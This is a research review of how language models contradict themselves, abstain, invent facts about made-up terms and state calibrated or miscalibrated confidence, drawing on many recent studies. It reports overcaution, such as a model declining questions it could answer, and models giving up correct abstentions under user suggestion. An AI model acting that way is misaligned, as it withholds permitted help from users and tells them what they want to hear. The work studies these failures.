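Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put 175 questions to 29 models, 20 times each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the 20 answers to each question side by side and sorted them into groups. Two answers went into different groups only if nobody could sincerely hold both. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the spread of a model's answers to that question is

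$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

*H* is the entropy of the groups, measured in nats. It is 0 when all 20 answers agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two positions. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives the effective number of positions, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

Sixteen of the models were ordinary chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5. They averaged 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 positions per question. Each took the same position in all 20 answers on 71 to 94% of the questions. The average doesn't show how the conflicting answers were distributed. A model would score 0.06 if it gave one dissenting answer in 20 on 30% of the questions, or if it split 12 to 8 on one question in eleven and was consistent on the rest.

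The other 13 models were versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on narrow and mostly odd material, such as code with undisclosed security flaws. This training raised the average spread by 0.10 to 0.85 nats in most cases. The original GPT-4.1 took the same position 20 times when asked "Who are you?", while the version trained on insecure code claimed five incompatible identities. That version had also lost 16 points on a school mathematics test, so general damage may explain some of its contradictions, but other versions contradicted themselves without such a loss. Consistency returned to normal in two models when half of their extra training data was harmless, which suggests that a company's more carefully customised model need not have this problem.

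These results are reassuring about chat models in general, but they probably understate how often a model contradicts itself about what it knows. Graham and colleagues chose questions with only one reasonable reading, and with either high stakes or an obvious right answer, so that nothing could excuse a contradiction. "Do you know this notation?" would not qualify, because a model can know a notation partly. None of their six categories covers knowledge of a subject, and the closest questions are about the model's own situation, such as which tools it has. Twenty samples can also miss a rare answer. A model that says "no" 5% of the time has a 36% chance of saying "yes" 20 times in a row.

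Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested abstention on a niche scientific subject. They used language models to build 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had one right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". A second version of each question replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models answered each version three times, in separate calls.

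When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the three Claude models 36 to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Abstention therefore depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so some answers scored as right may be wrong, and some abstentions may have been more sensible than their scores suggest.

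Three calls are enough for a rough measure of how consistently a model responds to the same question, but Wilcox and colleagues don't report how often the calls agree. They report rates pooled over the three calls or the median of the three. Astra's 63% abstention rate could mean that it abstains on the same questions every time, in which case its calls would never conflict. It could also mean that Astra has a 63% chance of abstaining each time it is asked any question, in which case the three calls would conflict on about 70% of questions.

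### Rewording the question

Graham and colleagues also ran a smaller test of wording. They wrote three versions of each of 20 short questions, one neutral and two with an irrelevant addition, such as an offer of a tip or a threat, and again sampled 20 answers to each version. Every ordinary chat model kept to one position across all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of these models did so on all 20. In the models whose answers varied appreciably, most of the variation was among answers to the same wording rather than between wordings. But most of the questions concerned popular misconceptions, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories, which are covered extensively in the models' training data.

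Wording matters more for facts that a model only partly knows. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-asked questions that a model had answered wrongly, using 30 paraphrases, several sets of instructions and five sampling settings. They called an error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, because the model could recall the fact without new information. They called it a confabulation if every version produced a confident wrong answer. A third label covered questions that the model never answered correctly but sometimes expressed uncertainty about.

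Even when some rewordings produced the right answer, most did not. For the median question of this kind, 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model. At a success rate of 15%, a user who rewords a question twice has a 28% chance of getting the right answer at least once, and one who rewords it ten times has an 80% chance. The second user would then have one right answer and about nine others, with nothing to show which was right.

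The labels varied less than the answers. Across sampling settings, the Llama model produced identical text 34% of the time, but the label stayed the same 85% of the time. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30.

One success in dozens of attempts is a lenient test of whether a model has access to a fact, because a model that guesses will eventually be right if the question has only a few plausible answers. Calderon and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires mostly correct answers to every wording, would count few of these facts as known. Kim and colleagues point out that further rewordings can turn a confabulation into an illusion but never the reverse, so their confabulation rate is an upper bound on how often the model lacks access to the fact.

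### Inventing the subject

Researchers can test whether a model falsely claims knowledge by asking it about an invented subject. Nobody knows anything about such a subject, so any claim to know it is false, and so is any description of it. With a real niche subject, researchers must first work out what the model knows. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models using 62,411 invented concepts.

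They built the concepts from parts of real ones, using 17 collections of medical, scientific and legal terms and of names of events, places and creative works. To make a term, they joined the start of one word to the end of another and swapped the result into an existing phrase. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then changed "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry". To make a name, they attached a distinctive phrase to a common pattern, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference.

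Some combinations produced by this method turn out to exist. Jung and Gonen searched for each of 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents used to train language models, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared there. They then removed some names that reused the same pattern too often. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 remaining concepts as real, and leaving those out barely changed the results. Two human raters found the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones, but rated the invented names noticeably less specific than real names, so some of these may have been easier to recognise as fakes.

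Jung and Gonen asked about each concept in several ways. Existence questions were direct, such as "Is X a real term?" or "Have you heard of X?" Other questions asked what X means, when it first appeared or where it comes from. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply as an abstention or a hallucination. Saying that the term was unfamiliar, asking for context and offering an openly tentative guess all counted as abstention, and any other reply counted as a hallucination. Four people labelled 120 of the replies, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

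Six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered questions about every concept. On average, they failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of the questions about meaning. Gemma 3 12B raised both averages substantially by failing to abstain on 46% of the existence questions and 87% of the meaning questions. Without it, the averages would be about 10% and 23%.

The gap was wider in some more capable models, which Jung and Gonen tested on a smaller set of 1,060 invented terms. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6.3% of the time when asked directly whether a term existed, and 41.6% of the time when asked what the term meant.

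| Share of replies that treated an invented term as real | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

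Jung and Gonen explain the gap by presupposition, which is what has to be true for a question to make sense. "What does entermolecule chemistry mean?" presupposes that the phrase has a meaning, so the user has in effect told the model that the term exists. To abstain, the model has to contradict the user. The question "Is entermolecule chemistry a real term?" leaves both answers open.

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because a question about a term's date also takes its existence for granted. Llama 3.1 8B treated an invented term as real in 26% of replies about meaning but in under 1% of replies about dates, far below even its rate for existence questions. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows more plausible answers than one about a date or a place. How they built the terms may also contribute. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" joins a real drug to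 a real skin condition, so a model can work out a sensible definition, but not a date, from the two words. The reply counts as a hallucination if it presents that definition as established fact.

A model can tell a user it hasn't heard of a subject, then define it when asked what it means. This contradiction doesn't depend on chance, so it would occur even if a server always returned the same answer to the same input. It is safer to ask first whether the thing exists. But the existence questions included both "Is it real?" and "Have you heard of it?", and Jung and Gonen don't report the results separately. A model could answer the two differently without contradicting itself, since something can be real but unfamiliar.

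### What makes a model accept an invented subject

Models were somewhat more likely to accept invented concepts that more closely resembled real ones, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2). Sometimes a model replaced the invented concept with a real one without mentioning the switch. For example, a model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death. A user who only half remembers the name of a niche subject could easily miss the switch.

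Larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. When asked what invented terms meant, Qwen 3 models hallucinated on 23% of questions at 1.7 billion weights, 8% at 14 billion and 14% at 32 billion. When asked where an invented event took place, the largest Qwen 3 model hallucinated on 43% of questions and the smallest on 33%. Llama's rate on the meaning of terms rose from 26% at 8 billion weights to 51% at 70 billion, but the larger model came from a later release, so the two differed in more than size.

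Models that write out their reasoning tended to do well on existence questions and badly on everything else. GPT-OSS 20B failed to abstain on 55% of meaning questions at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium setting. The extra reasoning may explain this drop, but so may the scoring. Jung and Gonen scored only finished replies, and at the medium setting the model ran out of space before answering about a fifth of these questions, possibly the hardest ones.

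Specialist training had no consistent effect either. MedGemma, a medical model, described invented medical terms as real 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. BioMistral, another medical model, did so 76% of the time, compared with 67% for its general counterpart. The legal model SaulLM described invented legal terms as real 90% of the time, compared with 64% for its general counterpart. Further training on a field gives a model more material for a convincing definition, but its effect on the model's ability to spot invented terms seems to depend on how the developers trained it.

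A model can decline to answer a question and still make false claims in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific factual claims about something related. Eleven of the 64, or 17%, included a claim that was false or referred to something nonexistent. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly said that no such event seemed to be documented, but then falsely claimed that a derailment near Atlanta's airport had grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

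### From invented subjects to real ones

Few users ask about concepts that don't exist, so the results matter mainly because models respond to rare subjects in much the same way. Jung and Gonen put the same questions to eight models about real concepts, some with no more than 15 appearances in Dolma and others with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare ones but only 0.31 with the rate on common ones. Abstentions on invented and rare concepts also took similar forms, with models expressing uncertainty, suggesting an alternative or asking for context in roughly the same proportions. When models abstained on common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed and said that the particular question didn't apply to it.

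This correlation is good evidence that a model's caution about invented names predicts its caution about rare ones, but not that the model can tell the two apart. The correlation would also be high if some models were cautious about every unfamiliar name and others about none. The cautious models would then reject invented subjects but also deny knowledge of real ones. There is some evidence of this, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common ones.

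Jung and Gonen counted abstentions on rare concepts without checking whether the models' other replies were correct, so their results can't show how often "I haven't heard of it" is false when the subject is real. No published study seems to have run the experiment needed for the opening example, which would repeat "do you know X?" on real niche subjects and test the model after each reply.

The closest experiment to this uses trivia. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gave models a question in one conversation and asked in another whether they knew the answer. GPT-5.2 had correctly answered 54% of the questions it said it didn't know, compared with 77% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most denials were therefore false, but they were still informative, because the models did worse on these questions than on the full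 set, where they got 85 to 93% right. The study did not measure how often asking again would have changed a "no" to a "yes", and a trivia question asks for one fact, while a niche subject contains many.

To study niche subjects, researchers would need exam questions the model didn't write. They would also need to try each wording many times and give the exam after every reply. They would have to decide whether to give it in the same conversation, because a model's earlier replies can affect its later ones.

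### Earlier answers and insistent users

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, directly tested the effect of an earlier answer. They collected wrong answers that four open models had given to hard research questions without any documents, then asked each question again with the model's own wrong answer already in the conversation. In one version, the model appeared to have said "The answer is" followed by that answer. In another, the user was certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. In the condition most relevant here, the model also received passages that were on topic but did not contain the right answer, so abstaining was usually the sensible response.

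The two versions had opposite effects. The confident earlier answer made Gemma 4 31B abstain 31.9 percentage points less often than with no earlier answer. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. With the confident answer in place, it still abstained on 190 of them but repeated the wrong answer on 160. An earlier answer thus seems to shape later replies much as the opening of a single reply shapes the rest of it.

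The insistent user, by contrast, raised abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss-120b and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5, and left Gemma almost unchanged. Nemotron, the fourth model, hardly ever abstained in any version. These results don't show that pressure from a user makes models more careful, because the insistent message also came from a different speaker and asked for confirmation, and a reply of "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining. Pagadala and colleagues say that their design can't separate these causes. When the passages did contain the right answer, the same message cut gpt-oss's accuracy from 95% to 82% and raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3%, so some of the added abstentions were unwarranted.

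A user's suggestions can also lead a model to give up an abstention. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from medical exam questions, so that "none of the above" was correct, and then proposed the wrong options one turn at a time. On questions from the United States licensing exam, the share of correct abstentions that lasted to the end was, on average across 17 models, 32.4 points lower than when the model saw all the options at once. When models had to defend a right answer in the same way, the drop was only 16.4 points. GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell by 21 to 35 points across three sets of medical questions.

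When these models gave up an abstention, they switched to a right suggestion about as often as to a wrong one. Suppose a model says "I don't know that notation," the user replies, "Isn't it the one for scheduling printers?" and the model agrees. Its agreement is little evidence that the guess was right or that the hint helped the model remember. However, "none of the above" is a judgement about a list of options, and a model may defend a plain "I don't know" more or less firmly.

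Earlier turns can affect a model's reply even without a wrong answer or a persistent user. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes conversations of one to nine turns in which the last question was always the same. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on that question after a series of answerable questions, and about as often or slightly more often after a series of unanswerable ones. GPT-4o-mini is now an old and small model, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, the same question about a niche subject may get a more confident reply at the end of a long and successful conversation than at the start of a new one.

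Conversation can also produce false denials of knowledge. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with facts that small open models had stated correctly when asked in two different wordings. They contradicted the model more and more insistently until it accepted a false answer, then repeated the original question with an instruction to ignore earlier claims. Of 126 such replies from five models, 68 were correct and 20 repeated the false answer. Another 36 abstained or hedged, although the model had stated the fact correctly shortly before.

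Most of the evidence that the conversation itself caused the errors comes from one model, Llama 3.2 3B. It answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole argument in its context, and 42 of 46 when the context held only the question and a neutral acknowledgement. The differences in the other models were too small to rule out chance. Starting a new session did not help a group of larger models that Dutta and colleagues accessed through commercial services. Those models were right in 79 of 87 cases with the conversation kept and 75 of 87 without it, though the wording of the final question also differed. A new session removes the influence of an earlier argument, but whether that improves the answer depends on the model.

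### Unfamiliar names in the context

Models can also stop accepting a statement as true when the context merely contains unfamiliar material. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models to label statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" as true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing each model 100 other statements. Some lists came from well-known fiction and placed Bikini Bottom, a cartoon town, in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names and placed the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. They measured the share of true statements that a model accepted at first but no longer called true afterwards.

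After the invented names, the median share was 51 to 53% for statements about cities and 49 to 67% for definitions of words. After the familiar fiction, it was 17 to 27% for cities and 29 to 34% for definitions. The difference was smaller for statements about medical treatments. The cartoon town had a weaker effect than Norminsk. If models answered "neither" because they took either list as a sign that the exercise was about imaginary worlds, the cartoon town's effect should have been at least as strong.

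The models' internal activity seemed much more stable. Dies and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise true statements from that activity, then retrained them with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true. Retraining changed the classification of fewer than 8% of the true statements the classifiers had originally accepted. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one method changes the model's input and the other changes only how a researcher interprets its activity. However, they suggest that a model can stop affirming a fact while its internal activity still contains the information needed to recognise it.

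The withdrawn statements included rare or obscure things, such as nard, a plant used in perfume, in 15 of the 21 models, and technical terms, such as the name of a genus of bacteria, in 12. This part of the study was exploratory, and another language model proposed the themes. If the pattern holds, the facts a model is most likely to withdraw are the kind that make up a niche subject, and a conversation about such a subject also fills the context with names that were rare in the model's training data. The lists were also unlike ordinary conversation, although shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements had similar effects. Dies and colleagues could not inspect the models' training data, so they judged familiarity from the origin of each name and from the probabilities the models gave to the words. They therefore claim only that familiarity is associated with stability, not that it is the cause.

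## Experiments on how well confidence matches correctness

A confidence figure can show how close a model came to saying "no" when it said "yes", which the answer alone doesn't show. Researchers can compare confidence figures with how often the model is right. There are several ways to get these figures, and a model can look well calibrated by one method and badly calibrated by another.

### Five ways to get a confidence figure

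The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. If a question has four lettered options, the probability the model gives to "B" as the next token is its confidence in option B. This works less well for free text, where one answer can be phrased in many ways. A model that is certain about the first American president still divides its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so neither looks certain. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) warns that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

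To measure P(True), a researcher has the model answer a question in free text, then shows it the question and answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)" is its confidence. Only two replies are possible, so the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same reply. The model usually can't tell that it wrote the answer, so it is judging a claim about the world rather than inspecting its own memory.

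P(IK) is the probability a model gives that it knows the answer to a question. The model estimates it before proposing an answer, and needs training to do so. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best P(IK) for that question was two-thirds. A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer, because some questions are easy to get right by guessing. A model that picks a random whole number from 1 to 100 when asked for a composite number will be right about three times in four.

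Verbalized confidence is the simplest to get, because the researcher just asks the model for a number. This works on any chat product, including those that don't provide token probabilities. But the number is generated text, so it can change on a retry and can reflect habits of wording. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models tend to avoid precise figures, as people do.

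Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, needs no statement of confidence at all. The researcher samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread, with the same formula that Graham and colleagues used to measure contradiction. Suppose the question is what year the obscure notation first appeared, and the model answers ten times. Six answers mean 1993, in various wordings, three mean 1995 and one means 1991. The semantic entropy is

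$$H = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum, which turns 0.90 into 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model would have scored the maximum if all ten answers were worded differently and the researcher had counted wordings instead of meanings.

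A second model usually does the grouping, putting two answers together only if each implies the other. "1993" implies "the early 1990s", but "the early 1990s" doesn't imply "1993". If one of the six answers had been "the early 1990s", it would have formed its own group and raised the entropy to 1.17, even though it is consistent with "1993". In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic grouping agreed with a human rater on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs of answers.

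The entropy also depends on the temperature. If each answer were a single token, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change the shares from 60, 30 and 10% to about 78, 20 and 2%. The entropy would drop to 0.59, although the model's knowledge would be the same. Some versions of the method weight each answer by its probability, but *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes these probabilities as unreliable on their own because slight changes to a model can shift them a lot.

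### The 2022 results and their limits

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights, most of which had only been pretrained. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including some written to mislead models, as long as the prompt listed all the options with letters before the model answered. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

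When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model could therefore be good at comparing four candidate answers and still be poor at recognising that none of them was right. Recognising this is closer to what a user needs from "I don't know".

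The models were worse at estimating P(True), the probability that their own answer was correct, than at judging answers that people had written. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. It improved with 20 examples in the prompt, and improved again for short answers when the model could compare its answer with four others it had sampled. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

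P(IK) worked well on the kind of question used to train it. After training on trivia alone, the largest model separated trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC was lower on most other tasks, but training on four kinds of task helped.

| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only (AUROC) | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
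| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Short Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Calibration transferred even less well. On the task of supplying a passage's last word, the trivia-trained version gave low confidence scores to nearly everything, even though the model could often supply the word. Its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always giving 50%.

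P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, also depended on the context. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, and rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues added an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The increase makes sense if P(IK) is used to predict whether the next answer will be right, but it shows that P(IK) doesn't measure only the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

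A model could predict fairly well which trivia questions it will get right just by learning which ones are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size, with different pretraining data, to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions that it alone got right than on those that only the other got right. This is evidence that P(IK) partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the effect is small. The test was demanding because questions that divide two similar models are likely to be borderline for both.

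Since then, the models that people use have had far more training after pretraining, which can distort their probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues saw this early in a model trained on human preferences, which looked badly miscalibrated until they recomputed its probabilities at a temperature of 2.5. With two options, that temperature lowers 99% to 86% without changing which option is more likely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o needed a temperature of 4.1, which lowers 99% to 75%. Companies also often withhold token probabilities, so much recent work relies on models' stated confidence.

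### Stated confidence in recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on each of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, on which a random guesser who always says 25% gets 0.1875 and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent release, did worst at 0.367.

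A good Brier score depends partly on being right often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%, but actually scored 0.105. On this comparison, the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's did. However, one volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, and the mix of very easy and impossible questions made right and wrong answers easier to separate.

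Results also differed by type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. Some questions had answers that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The stronger models stated about 25% confidence on these but were right more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options made the right one easier to guess. Flash-Lite was also slightly underconfident on these questions, but it was severely overconfident when asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A model may be better at recognising a question that can't be answered from memory than at recognising that its memory of a real text is poor.

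A model's confidence can match its accuracy better on one set of questions than on another. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 34 questions about images of charts and tables, each in three versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint best in the previous test, was right 84.3% of the time, though its stated confidence averaged 97.8%. GPT-5.6-sol had almost the same average confidence, 97.9%, and was right 97.1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time, but its average confidence was only 89.3%. The questions tested reading rather than recall, but the results show that a user can't interpret "98%" without knowing which model produced it and on what kind of task.

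Models tend to be overconfident when they predict their success before starting a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three developers estimated their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks. All were overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same overconfidence on longer tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell by more, so the gaps grew by 2 or 3 points.

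*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* also found that higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but overconfidence grew with difficulty. If the pattern extends to recall, a model's stated confidence will be most inflated on niche subjects, where users are least able to notice.

### Confidence that allows for rewording

Token probabilities have similar problems on simple facts. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested 29 models on 7,731 facts, such as the country where a given person died. They put each possible answer into a full sentence, computed each sentence's probability and converted these probabilities into shares that added up to 1. The top answer's share was consistently higher than the model's accuracy. When answers were grouped by that share, it differed from accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B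 and 19 for Gemma 3 12B.

Kissling and colleagues got much better figures by writing each sentence in five ways. Suppose a model picks Afghanistan in four of the five, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and Iran in the fifth. Their best method adds up the confidences for Afghanistan and divides by five:

$$\frac{0.9+0.8+0.7+0.6+0}{5} = 0.60$$

Using only the first wording would have given a figure of 0.9. Using the averaged figure reduced the calibration error from 11 points to 3 for Qwen and from 19 to 5 for Gemma.

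Counting votes alone would give 0.8 in this example. In practice it did worse than averaging, with a Brier score for Qwen of 0.153 compared with 0.095. Kissling and colleagues conclude that simple agreement between answers isn't enough to capture confidence. Their version of semantic entropy was also poorly calibrated, but they subtracted the entropy from 1 and treated the result as a probability, which it isn't. The poor calibration is therefore weak evidence about how well semantic entropy ranks answers.

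The study is a limited guide to chat products because none of its models had more than 12 billion weights, and each question came with a fixed list of answers, usually six or seven. Kissling and colleagues don't expect their error figures to carry over to open-ended questions. They also found that the better-calibrated models were mostly the more accurate ones. A model that is right nearly all the time can be well calibrated by being confident nearly all the time, but that would not make its confidence reliable on subjects it knows badly.

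### Whether models act on their confidence

A model could have a useful internal signal of confidence and still be bad at expressing it as a number. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by not asking for a number. He first tested 17 models on hard science and trivia questions. In a second round, the Delegate Game, each model could answer a question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate whose earlier results it had seen. The aim was to maximize the team's correct answers, so a model should have delegated the questions it was likely to get wrong.

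Ackerman then measured how closely the choice to answer followed the model's success in the first round, after removing the influence of visible features such as topic and length. This partial correlation would be 1 for perfect self-knowledge and 0 for none. Many models scored above 0, and newer ones generally scored higher, but the highest value across all models and question sets was 0.3. A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation that the visible features leave unexplained.

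Whether a model answers correctly is a crude measure of its confidence, because a lucky guess counts the same as a firmly remembered answer. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also used the spread of probability across the answer options in the first round. This spread correlated with the choice to delegate at nearly 0.5 in the best case and more weakly for most models, so these models seem to draw on something related to their own uncertainty.

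The models also relied on superficial cues when deciding which questions to delegate. Their guesses at how many college-educated people would know the answer, together with features such as topic, often predicted delegation as well as their own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the features that influenced delegation pushed it in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. A model that denies knowing a niche subject may similarly be responding to how obscure the name looks.

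Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore both the model and its teammate working alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. Two models with equally good internal signals of whether they know an answer could therefore make opposite claims about knowing a subject, because one needs more confidence before it answers.

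Ackerman's results are correlations, so they can't show that confidence causes the choice. Kumaran and colleagues tested causation in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by changing the confidence signal inside a model. They first measured confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions with no option to abstain, then added that option and asked again. GPT-4o's earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty was. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

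Researchers averaged Gemma 3 27B's internal activity over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They added the difference to the model's activity as it read new questions, or subtracted it. The model normally abstained on 28% of these questions. Adding the difference at full strength cut abstention to 7%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

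This is good evidence that something in the model's activity controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted questions into high and low confidence by how far the best answer was ahead of the option to abstain, so the pattern may have partly encoded a tendency to abstain. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, but that measure includes the probability of abstaining, so it overlaps with the outcome it is meant to explain.

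Even if a model uses its confidence to decide when to abstain, it can abstain accurately only to the extent that its confidence matches correctness. Gemma's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. GPT-4o's confidence did much better, at 0.90, but the model was very cautious. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6%, and only 30.0% of all its responses were right answers. If abstaining was the only change in its responses, it would have been right on about six in ten of the questions it declined. The prompt had encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

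Kumaran and colleagues also asked the four models in their main analysis to rate their confidence in words. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. A model's stated confidence therefore reflects something relevant to its behaviour. The models Wang and colleagues tested almost never declined to answer, however large the penalty, which shows that this link can fail when the task or prompt changes.

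### Training models to state confidence faithfully

Developers can train a model's stated confidence to match how likely its answers are to be correct. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. The trained model still got some questions wrong but tended to express uncertainty about them, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

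The other target for stated confidence is the model's own consistency. If the model answers 1993 six times out of ten, a stated confidence of 60% is faithful, whether or not 1993 is the right year. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google trained small models towards this target in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

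Liu and colleagues trained models to attach a confidence figure to each sentence. They sampled several responses to each question and estimated the model's real confidence in a sentence from how consistently the responses supported it. They rewarded the model for stating figures close to this estimate, and gave smaller rewards for correct answers, for matching confidence to correctness, and for following the format.

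What was new was a second level of self-assessment. The model also predicted what share of its confidence figures would turn out to be faithful. If *F*<sub>pred</sub> is this prediction and *F*<sub>actual</sub> the true share, the accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

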